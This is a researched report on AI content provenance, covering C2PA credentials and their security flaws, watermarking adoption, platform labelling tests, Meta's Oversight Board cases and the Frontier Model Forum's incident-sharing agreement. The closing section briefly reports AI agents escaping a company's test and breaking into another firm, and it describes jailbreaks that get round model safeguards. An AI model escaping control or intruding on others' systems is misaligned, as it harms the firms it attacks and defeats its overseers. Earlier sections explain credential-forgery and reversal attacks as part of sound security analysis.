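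Later laws are consistent with some influence from the framework but don't prove it. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 distinguishes a "latent" disclosure in the file from a "manifest" one that people can see, as PAI's framework does under other names. The EU proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, before PAI began drafting, so that idea, at least, did not start with the framework.

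### The 2025 recommendations

PAI called the framework a living document and planned to review it every year. In March 2024 it listed changes for future versions, such as using more than one method of disclosure, setting a clearer threshold for when content is synthetic enough to need a label, and adding guidance on consent for people who are dead or missing. None of these changes was in the text on its website in August 2026.

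Several of them appeared instead in a separate set of recommendations that PAI published in June 2025. PAI said companies should give people context about where media came from rather than a yes-or-no label, and the industry should agree on which edits are significant enough to disclose. It also said that anyone depicting the dead or missing should consult their relatives or estates, and that builders and distributors should review their policies every quarter. Supporters have not signed up to these recommendations.

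The 2025 document also goes further on verification than the framework did. It recommends that organisations publish regular compliance reports, audit themselves and "consider third-party verification for high-stakes applications". PAI did not offer to do the verification itself. TikTok (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had become a PAI sponsor and joined two of its steering committees. PAI would be badly placed to audit companies that help fund it, even if their support is sincere.

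## Who adopted the C2PA provenance standard, and what drew them in?

PAI's framework let toolmakers decide how to signal that AI had made something. The C2PA standard specifies what such a signal must contain, so anyone with free software can check whether an image has one. Large AI companies, camera makers and some newsrooms have adopted it, though in 2025 most image generators had not. Companies seem to have adopted it when it suited their other businesses or when a law was approaching. A seat on C2PA's steering committee was a poor predictor of whether a company's products used the standard.

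### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a photographer takes a news picture with a camera that attaches Content Credentials.

1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. C2PA calls these facts assertions. An image generator would record that AI made the picture.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the image, which is a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the pixels. This ties the assertions to one particular image, and C2PA calls it a hard binding.
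3. The camera combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with a secret key. Other people's software can check the signature with a matching public key, but can't produce one.
4. The camera stores the claim, the assertions and the signature in the file as a package called a manifest.
5. A reader's software, known as a validator, recalculates the hash and checks the signature. It also checks the signer's certificate, which links the key to a particular product or organisation, against C2PA's trust list. Without the list, a forger could make a certificate at home and sign as a famous camera maker.

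If the photographer crops the picture in Photoshop, which supports the standard, Photoshop writes a new manifest that records the crop and links to the camera's. If she uses an editor that doesn't support the standard, the old manifest may survive, but its hash will no longer match the picture and a validator will report the mismatch.

A screenshot creates a new file with no manifest, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely. An image without a manifest could therefore be synthetic or a genuine photograph that passed through a messaging app.

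C2PA's remedy is the soft binding. The signer keeps a copy of the manifest in an online database and either hides an identifier in the image as a watermark or stores a fingerprint, a code calculated from the image's appearance. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint should stay recognisable after cropping or a change of colour, but IPTC (2026) warns that watermarks and fingerprints both produce false matches and miss real ones.

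Even an intact credential does not show that a picture is truthful, because a camera would sign a photograph of a staged scene the same way as any other.

### Who runs C2PA

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021 as a Linux Foundation project. The steering committee is the top membership tier and guides the technical work. IPTC counted more than 400 general and contributing members in the tiers below it in July 2026. Organisations can use the standard without joining.

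C2PA's figure of more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" can't refer to its own membership alone. It probably includes members of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which reports a similar number.

Twitter joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2021, followed by Sony in March 2022 and the advertising group Publicis in June 2023. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined between February and September 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. IPTC's list of committee members in July 2026 no longer included Arm, Intel or Twitter.

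The second wave reflects a change in the standard's purpose. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers first designed their system to certify genuine news. C2PA later extended its standard to disclosing AI-generated content, which gave AI companies a use for it. The same four companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would work on watermarking or provenance, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Because these pressures came so close together, the dates can't show which of them persuaded the companies to join.

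The committee may have improved the standard, but a seat on it didn't reliably lead companies to use it. OpenAI and TikTok were both using credentials before they took their seats. Google and Meta took their seats first, but Google's Gemini still used other kinds of marking when researchers tested it in 2025, and Meta's generator still seemed to lack credentials when Indicator tested it. Runway and the French company Mistral attached credentials without having a seat.

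### A test of 50 image generators

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports the broadest test of watermarking by image generators. It covered 50 popular systems, most of them from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store and ten from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

The researchers generated at least two images with each system, using one prompt for a PhD student and another for an obvious deepfake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then examined the metadata, ran C2PA's verification tool and the watermark detectors they could find, and read the companies' documentation and any available code.

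Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) marked their images in a form that software could read, and five of those marked only some of their images.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Marked at least some images | Marked consistently | Used C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms running their own models | 10 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Apps that connect to another firm's model | 15 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
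| Apps that don't disclose whose model they use | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 14 | 5 |

The five that used C2PA were ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly, Runway, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. Seven others added ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit because it carries no signature. Eight used invisible watermarks, including Gemini, which also added metadata.

Marks often disappeared when other companies built on the same models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply most of the open models behind the smaller apps, and both use a free watermarking program with some of their models. Yet Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect that watermark in many apps built on those models. Most marking happens after a model has generated the image, so a developer who downloads the model can skip that step, deliberately or not. The researchers suggest building the watermark into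 the model itself. App developers would have to remove it deliberately, and a handful of model makers could cover a large part of the market.

Visible labels were rarer still. Four systems (8%) always put one on the deepfake image, and another five let users remove it or applied it only in the free version, for a total of nine (18%). Two of the ten firms with their own models used visible labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues think large firms avoid them because they spoil the product, not because they are difficult or expensive to add. Some small companies charged customers to remove the label.

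The results fit the prediction that companies adopt the cheap parts of a framework first. Customers don't notice metadata, so adding it loses a company few sales. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many of the firms that marked images run a search engine or a media platform. Such firms may want to keep AI images out of their own feeds and training data. This motive is plausible, but the researchers did not ask companies for their reasons. Size is another possible explanation, since large firms have more engineers and more to fear from regulators.

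The 38% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers could have missed marks that companies kept secret, and saving images from apps with no download button may have removed some metadata. The figure also dates from more than a year before the EU's requirement to mark AI content took effect.

### What adopters pay and what they get

Camera makers have reason to adopt the standard because a camera that can authenticate its photographs is worth more to professional users as synthetic pictures become more common. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have all released cameras that can sign images, and Canon sells its system specifically to news organisations. Phone makers followed later, with Google adding credentials to its Pixel range and Samsung attaching them to pictures that people edit with AI on its Galaxy S25. Apple was "engaging" with work on content authenticity by October 2026, according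 to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

Newsrooms pay more to adopt the standard and benefit less from it. A certificate that identifies a publisher costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year, but IPTC expects most of the expense to come from adding signing to existing systems. Publishing software often creates several sizes of each picture, and the newsroom has to sign every one. It may also have to reconfigure its content delivery networks so that they don't strip out the provenance data. France Télévisions has done this work for its daily news programme, which it signs as a single video file.

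Few readers see the benefit of credentials, because most need a browser extension to find out that a picture has them. LinkedIn shows a small icon that opens the details, but it removes the underlying data from the image it displays, so a sceptical reader can't check the details with another tool. For a newsroom that signs its pictures today, most of the benefit would come later, if platforms cooperate.

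Platforms can benefit sooner, because credentials let them label AI content automatically instead of guessing. TikTok was the first major social media platform to support the standard when it joined C2PA, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers*. C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated by July 2026. That total includes content identified by watermarks or labelled by creators, so it does not show how much the credentials contributed.

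Synthesia, an AI video company that supports PAI's framework, used to leave credentials off by default. It said that signing videos used computing power, few customers asked for credentials, and platforms stripped them anyway.

In July 2026, Synthesia reversed its earlier policy and began adding C2PA data to eligible videos by default. It linked the change to EU and California rules that were about to take effect (Synthesia, 2026). Computing power still cost money and many platforms still stripped the data, but some of Synthesia's customers now had disclosure duties, which gave them a reason to want the feature.

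The change was limited. In July, viewers could see the credentials in Synthesia's own video player, but the company was still working on attaching them to downloaded files. Business customers often download videos to use elsewhere, where viewers would most need to know a video's origin.

The Content Authenticity Initiative plays down the role of law. It says that its growth "didn't happen because of hype, regulation, or any single technology shift", but also that regulation "undeniably accelerated awareness and adoption in 2025". Both could be true. The founders and the first camera makers acted years before any legal duty applied to them, so law can't explain their decisions, but it is a much better explanation for Synthesia's.

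### SynthID, a watermark that one company built

Google's SynthID spread without a coalition or a public specification. Google developed the watermark for its own AI products and then offered it to other firms. The watermark changes an image in ways that are too small to notice but that a matching detector can find. Nvidia became the first outside partner in 2025, when it began marking videos from one of its Cosmos models, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. By May 2026, the outside partners also included OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs (InfoQ, 2026). Google had by then marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026).

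OpenAI's decision is the most surprising, because Google is a direct competitor and OpenAI had previously argued that determined users could evade watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a watermark survives more editing and sharing than metadata but carries less information. OpenAI therefore puts both on its images, as Google does with Gemini's.

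A company can benefit from SynthID without waiting for anyone else. With it, OpenAI can recognise its own images even after a platform has stripped their metadata. The benefit of C2PA depends much more on every company that handles the file. SynthID also came as a working product, so firms could adopt it without negotiating how it should work first.

OpenAI did not use SynthID for text, although Google had released the text version as free, open-source software. It built its own text watermark, textGrain, and uses it for ChatGPT's output in the EU to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI wanted more control over the trade-off between making text easy to detect and keeping the answers varied. In its own tests, textGrain detected a share of marked samples similar to or higher than SynthID's. OpenAI may be more willing to depend on a competitor for images than for text, which is its main product.

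Meta also developed its own watermark, Content Seal. A Reuters test in July 2026 found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service from the European Broadcasting Union. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each offer a public detector that looks for content from the company's own tools. Someone with a suspicious picture may therefore have to try four websites, even though two of the companies use the same watermark.

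An open standard for watermarks would be hard to create because people could use a published method to remove the mark. IPTC therefore argues that strong watermarks have to remain proprietary. Adobe did publish a watermarking method, TrustMark, but it protects only against accidental loss. Adopting SynthID is quicker for each company, but the public must rely on Google and its partners to say what carries the mark, whereas anyone can write software to read C2PA credentials.

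### Security flaws in the standard

Some of C2PA's early adopters attached credentials that were easier to forge than they appeared. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the security firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency (NSA). They used formal methods, which test mathematically whether a protocol guarantees what its designers intended, and also tried to fool real validators.

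C2PA promises that validators can detect both tampering with the credentials and changes to the protected parts of the file. The team concluded that the standard kept neither promise. It also failed to meet three other goals the team considered essential, including that validators should agree with one another.

Signing dates were one weakness. An outside service can add a trusted timestamp to show when a tool signed a file, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. The team did this to an image, and validators displayed the altered date without a warning.

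Stolen or misused keys were a more serious problem. When a key is no longer safe, its certificate should be revoked so that validators reject it, but C2PA made checking for revocation optional out of concern for privacy. In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI image. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still accepted the signature on Horshack's image. Another validator rejected it, but neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

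The standard also lets a device leave some data unprotected so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photograph's location unprotected. The team inserted a false location, and a validator displayed it as if nothing had changed. Credentials can also fail validation as they age. An image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file.

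C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply, but it adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, in January 2026. Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the team's concerns. The closest thing to a defence comes from IPTC, which works with C2PA and signs its own images. It wrote in July that C2PA had fixed problems in early versions, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that the technology relies on the same cryptography as internet banking. The critics agree that the cryptography is sound but object to how C2PA combined the components. Requiring a timestamp doesn't help much if an attacker can replace it.

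The verdict may be somewhat harsher than the evidence supports. In a February talk, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) took the milder view that C2PA met its limited goal of revealing tampering but considered that goal insufficient. An attacker also needs some skill to exploit most of these flaws. Still, people outside the coalition found them in products already on sale.

Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, shares some of the concern. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, someone could take a real photograph of a protest, change a tiny detail with an AI tool and let the tool accurately record the AI edit. A platform might then label the whole photograph as AI-generated. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms show viewers where an image was edited, and that C2PA keep inviting people to attack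 its specifications.

### Would faster adoption have been better?

In January 2025, the NSA and allied agencies stressed the importance of widespread adoption of the C2PA standard (US Department of Defense, *Content Credentials*, 2025). Fifteen months later, an NSA researcher was among those warning that premature adoption could worsen misinformation. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider the standard's uses separately.

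Image generators could probably have adopted C2PA sooner with little harm. Their credentials mainly disclose that AI made a picture, and a company that volunteers this has no obvious reason to forge it. If a credential is missing or broken, viewers know about as much as they did before. Reversal attacks are a real drawback, but they depend more on how platforms display credentials than on how many generators attach them.

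Forgers have a strong incentive to fake proof that a photograph is genuine. If courts and newspapers had relied on credentials in 2025, a fake with a valid Nikon signature could have been more convincing than one with no signature. Early adopters can also be stuck with old designs. The Leica and Nikon cameras use older versions of the standard, and a manufacturer can't fix a camera whose owner never updates it.

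Wider adoption would also expose more people to privacy risks. In August 2026, Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, recounted a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker installs editing software that supports C2PA and enters her name, email address and country. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but its credentials might identify her. IPTC advises news organisations to remove all existing credentials before publication and add their own. That protects a source from the public, but the newsroom will already have received the file with its original credentials.

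Early adoption did have one clear benefit, in that it exposed the flaws. Horshack found Nikon's weakness because Nikon had put the feature in a camera he could test. A limited release to people who understood its limits would have taught C2PA much the same at less risk. Critics took a similar view in 2026, advising people to treat the standard as an emerging technology and not yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

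## Do platforms that promised to label AI content do it?

A generator's Content Credentials do little for social media users unless the platform reads them and shows a label. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Meta promised in 2024 to use the C2PA standard to label AI-generated images, TikTok and LinkedIn promised that year to use it for AI-generated video, and Pinterest made the same promise as Meta in April 2025.

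Journalists and academics have since tested the platforms four times by posting AI-generated files and looking for labels. The platforms did badly in October 2025 and much better in September 2026, but most of the deceptive videos and images that people post still have no label.

### Four upload tests

The Washington Post made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its Content Credentials identified it as AI-generated. Reporters then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open. All eight platforms removed the credentials.

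A test with one video can't show how often a platform fails to label AI content. Meta and Pinterest also hadn't promised to label video, since they had only mentioned images. TikTok and LinkedIn had.

Indicator ran a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

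In March 2026 Indicator repeated its test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The results depended partly on the device Indicator used to upload the file.

In the most recent test, run after the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content had begun to apply, platforms labelled 36 of 59 AI-generated uploads, or 61%. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. On 21 September the team posted all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube as well, then checked for labels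 after 24 hours.

| Platform | The Washington Post, October 2025 (one video) | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Not labelled | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | Not labelled | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | Labelled in the description | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| LinkedIn | Not labelled | 67% | Not tested |
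| Pinterest | Not labelled | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Not labelled | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Each test used different files, so a rise from one column to the next is only rough evidence of progress. One file changes YouTube's September score by more than 12 points. Platforms can also get worse at recognising content from a particular tool. IPTC reported that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March, but YouTube missed the OpenAI video in September.

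### Deepfakes that people actually post

Platforms can label AI content more easily in upload tests than in everyday use, because testers leave the generators' marks intact and tend to choose well-known tools. Fifteen of the 17 files in the September test carried a machine-readable mark, while only 38% of the 50 image generators in the earlier study marked any of their output.

Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms in late August 2026, using 15 search terms related to public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers examined a sample of 500 and found 75 deepfakes, which they defined, following EU guidelines, as realistic synthetic content that a viewer could take for authentic. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

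Of the 43 deepfakes found under the risk-related terms, 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true rate for this kind of content could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Platforms labelled a higher share of the deepfakes found under AI-related terms, perhaps because people who mention AI in a caption are more willing to disclose it.

The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs that it was, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Missing them doesn't necessarily make the platforms look better than they are, because the platforms had labelled five posts in which the researchers found no clear signs. The study also left out any deepfakes that platforms had already deleted.

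### From the generator to the viewer

A viewer sees a label only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives until someone uploads the file, and the platform reads the mark and shows the result.

1. Generators marked 880 of the videos, about the same share as in the September test.
2. A fifth of those lost the mark before upload, because someone recorded the screen, used editing software that dropped the mark or downloaded the video from a platform that had removed it. That leaves 704.
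3. The platform recognises 85% of the remaining marks, or about 598.
4. The platform puts 60% of its labels on the video itself and the rest in the description. About 359 videos end up with a label that people can see while scrolling.

Only 36% of the videos have a visible label, although each step works at least 60% of the time. The 60% is the share of Instagram's labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found directly visible in their August data. The survival and recognition rates are invented.

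If the platform moved all of its labels out of the description, 598 videos would have a visible label. That is more than if it recognised every mark (422) or if every generator marked its output (408). TikTok and X already show all of their labels directly, so moving the labels wouldn't need new technology.

A platform that removes credentials after upload can still label the post, because it can read the credentials first. But the credentials will be missing if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. In September the platforms were still removing most marks, although the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors look for survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own machine-readable mark to the videos and images it had labelled.

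Labels can also mislead people about the claims that images illustrate. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it only indicates whether the image was AI-generated.

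### C2PA members compared with X

X is the only one of the four platforms in the September test whose owner was not on C2PA's steering committee. Twitter joined the committee in 2021, but The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the company had been a member only until Elon Musk bought it. X was still not on the committee in July 2026, though it may have rejoined C2PA at a lower membership tier.

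In September 2026, the three platforms whose companies had a C2PA committee seat labelled 29 of 42 uploads (69%), compared with 7 of 17 (41%) for X. We would expect this if membership helped, but the numbers are small, and three more labels would have put X level with TikTok. X also labelled both OpenAI files and the one from Runway, all of which carried Content Credentials, while TikTok missed all three. In The Washington Post's test, X and Snapchat, which appeared to have no ties to C2PA, did no worse than most of the members.

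Even a large gap between X and the members would prove little, because X is the only non-member and differs from the other three in ways unrelated to C2PA. For example, it is the only one of the four that doesn't require creators to label realistic AI content, and it doesn't disclose how it detects such content. Musk also changed much else about the company after buying it.

### Why Instagram improved so much

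Instagram labelled 14% of uploads in March and 82% in September, a far larger gain than TikTok's or YouTube's. The choice of tools is unlikely to explain this. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten tools, but Instagram labelled all five September files made with those three companies' tools. If it had still been labelling about one in seven, it would have been very unlikely to label all five.

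However, the files may have changed. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* that OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May. Toolmakers may also have begun adding the kind of metadata that Instagram already read.

There is better evidence that Meta improved Instagram's own systems. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, reported in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* that Meta could automatically label only still images and relied on users to disclose AI-generated video. Six months later, Instagram automatically labelled six of the eight test videos. It also labelled an image from the AI company Luma on which the researchers had found only a visible watermark, so Instagram may now be able to detect AI content without metadata.

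The EU's new law could have prompted this work. It took effect on 2 August, seven weeks before the test, and mainly requires companies to mark what their AI tools produce. It doesn't directly require platforms to label what their users post, but Meta also makes AI tools and may have preferred to improve its marking and labeling at the same time. The law could also have helped Instagram by leading other companies to mark their output more reliably.

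But the Oversight Board criticised Meta's labelling during the same six months, and Meta may have been planning the changes anyway. Researchers could test whether the law was responsible by uploading the same files to Instagram from inside and outside the EU. If Instagram labelled far more of the files uploaded inside the EU, the law would be the most likely cause. No such comparison was reported for any of the four tests.

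### Explanations for missing labels

Much of the March result is due to companies using different signals. IPTC found that LinkedIn read C2PA data but not the ordinary photo metadata that Meta's generator used, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds of data but could interpret only OpenAI's simpler version of C2PA, so it missed Google's files. Each platform could recognise output from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%.

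Instagram had the opposite problem to LinkedIn. It read the ordinary metadata but not C2PA, so it could have recognised Meta's own images, which would be roughly a third of the total if the three companies supplied equal shares. It labelled only 14%, so something else must have gone wrong too. IPTC recommends that generators attach both kinds of data. Differences between signals may still have been a problem in September, when TikTok labelled both of Google's files but neither of OpenAI's, although all four carried Content Credentials.

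Missing metadata is a good explanation for the unlabelled deepfakes but not for the failed upload tests. The Oversight Board pointed out that some AI tools don't attach metadata and that users can easily remove it. Anyone who wants to deceive people has a reason to remove it. The testers had no reason to remove such marks, and in September most of their files carried them.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure was "not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. Both men are inferring the platforms' motives from outside, but the evidence from Google and Meta supports them. Each company owns both a generator and a platform, so it could have labelled its own images without anyone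 else's help, yet in October 2025 both regularly failed to do so.

By September 2026 all four platforms labelled every test file from their own company's AI tools, which suggests that the earlier failures had more to do with attention than with technical difficulty. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms already read C2PA data but sometimes used it internally without showing it to users, which also suggests that technical difficulty was not the main problem.

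The companies gave few explanations, so it is hard to judge whether they had good reasons for not labelling more AI content. Google told The Washington Post that adoption would "take time", while Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and OpenAI did not respond. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator on background in October that labelling was a work in progress, and did not dispute its findings. Claire Leibowicz, of the Partnership on AI, argued that companies facing real technical obstacles should name them so that others could help.

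Platforms might also avoid labels because labels could reduce engagement, but the evidence for that effect is mixed. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which engagement fell on posts with AI labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tested ten label designs and found no effect. Nobody has shown that a platform held back labels for this reason.

Lost attention is a more convincing explanation for creators' behaviour. Creators applied 42% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok, so creators' reluctance to disclose could considerably reduce the number of labels.

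Platforms also risk labelling too much, as Meta did with its "Made with AI" label in 2024. Detection software that works without metadata makes such mistakes more likely. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels it adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

### Meta's replies to its Oversight Board

Meta has had to explain its labelling in more detail than other platforms because the Oversight Board can question it about particular cases. In June 2025 the Board considered a probably manipulated audio clip of two Iraqi Kurdish politicians discussing rigging an election. Euronews (2025) reported that the Board called Meta's failure to label every copy of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable".

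The Board's next major criticism concerned a video that seemed to show ruined buildings in Haifa during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted the video, which received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. Another system sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because Meta sends them more posts than they can handle. In November, the company decided that the video did not break its misinformation rules and left it up, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025).

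Meta's labels failed in two ways. The ordinary "AI Info" label depended on the uploader disclosing that the video was synthetic, which a page posing as a news source was unlikely to do. The stronger "High Risk AI" label, for content likely to deceive people about important matters, required a decision by Meta's in-house policy staff. They reviewed the video only after the Board had chosen the case, and they concluded that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

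In March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision not to add the stronger label. It called the existing ways of labelling video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI content, and said it was concerned by reports that Meta wasn't using C2PA consistently even for its own AI tools. The Board accepted that industry-wide technical problems, such as missing metadata, might explain Meta's limited methods, but said it was up to the company to respond to them. Its seven recommendations included that Meta attach Content Credentials to everything its AI tools make and show them to users.

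In its reply on 8 May, Meta declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content and said that its existing processes already covered a recommendation about reviewing dangerous misinformation. It described three recommendations, on credentials, detection tools and watermarks, as partly implemented. It said it was assessing whether it was feasible to follow two others, which were to use the high-risk labels more often and to explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI content.

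In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Khaled Mansour, the Board's co-chair, welcomed the partial steps in the reply but pointed out that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. He also said that Meta had implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021, at least in part. That is a better record than the labelling case alone suggests, though the figure doesn't show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway.

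The Board still held this view in September. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board now wanted Meta to prioritize AI content that users report. Instagram did well in the upload test four days after this criticism. Both can be true because a platform can get better at reading the marks on uploads that keep them while still failing to review a deceptive video that has none.

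In December 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI content and extended its disclosure rule to realistic images, which Instagram had previously left out. The limit on a post lasts until the creator discloses the use of AI or wins an appeal. Harrison Dupré reported that Meta also stops recommending accounts to new users if they break the rule repeatedly. Meta had earlier told the Board that it penalised only repeated failures, and only when staff had escalated the case.

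Unlabelled posts may now attract less attention than labelled ones, which gives creators a reason to disclose. But *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the change as putting more of the responsibility on creators, and the Board had objected in March to Meta's reliance on self-disclosure. Meta can penalise only the posts it detects, so people who remove the marks from their videos will be the hardest to catch.

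## Do AI companies share incidents with one another and the public?

Outsiders usually learn that a model did something dangerous during an internal test, or that a customer got round its safeguards, only if the company, a victim or an employee tells them. Labelling is easier to check, because anyone can upload an AI-made video and see whether the platform labels it.

In March 2025 six large AI developers agreed to tell one another about some of these problems. They say they have done so, and they have worked together against rivals that copy their models. But when AI agents escaped from a company's test in 2026, the first public report came from a firm the agents had broken into.

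### Sharing, reporting and public records

"Incident sharing" can refer to companies sharing information privately with one another, reporting incidents to a public authority, or contributing to records that anyone can read.

| | Private sharing | Reporting to an authority | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Frontier Model Forum agreement | California's frontier AI law | AI Incident Database |
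| What prompts it | Nothing specific, as it is continuous | An event that meets a legal definition | Usually a news story |
| Who supplies the information | Member companies | Developers | Journalists, researchers and volunteers |
| Who sees it | Other members | Government officials | Anyone |
| Legal duty to take part | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary, private sharing suits near misses and early warning signs, while reporting to an authority suits serious events. Under that division, the public has to trust the companies to handle everything below the legal threshold for reporting.

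### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The FMF had a mandate from its launch to set up a way of sharing information about AI safety, and the companies that signed the White House commitments made a similar promise that same month. The agreement took another 20 months. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that every member signed, and that the agreement covers three kinds of information:

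- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members might share the names of suspected attackers and the methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

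The FMF spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of the agreement and its legal protections. Companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or detecting attacks, so a company that learns of a rival's dangerous capability is not supposed to use the information to build a better product. The FMF runs the exchange confidentially and tries to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In describing the agreement, the FMF mentions no minimum that members must share, no deadline and no penalty for not sharing.

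In February 2026 the FMF announced that its members had "successfully shared the covered information", including collections of jailbreaks. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the FMF had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. But it did not publish how many items members had shared, how many companies had contributed or how long sharing took, so one company might have supplied nearly everything. In May the FMF added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example.

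The FMF has a good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. It could still publish the number of items shared, the number of contributors and the typical delay between discovery and sharing. Companies have signed the agreement, but without such figures, the only evidence that they implement it comes from the FMF, their own organisation.

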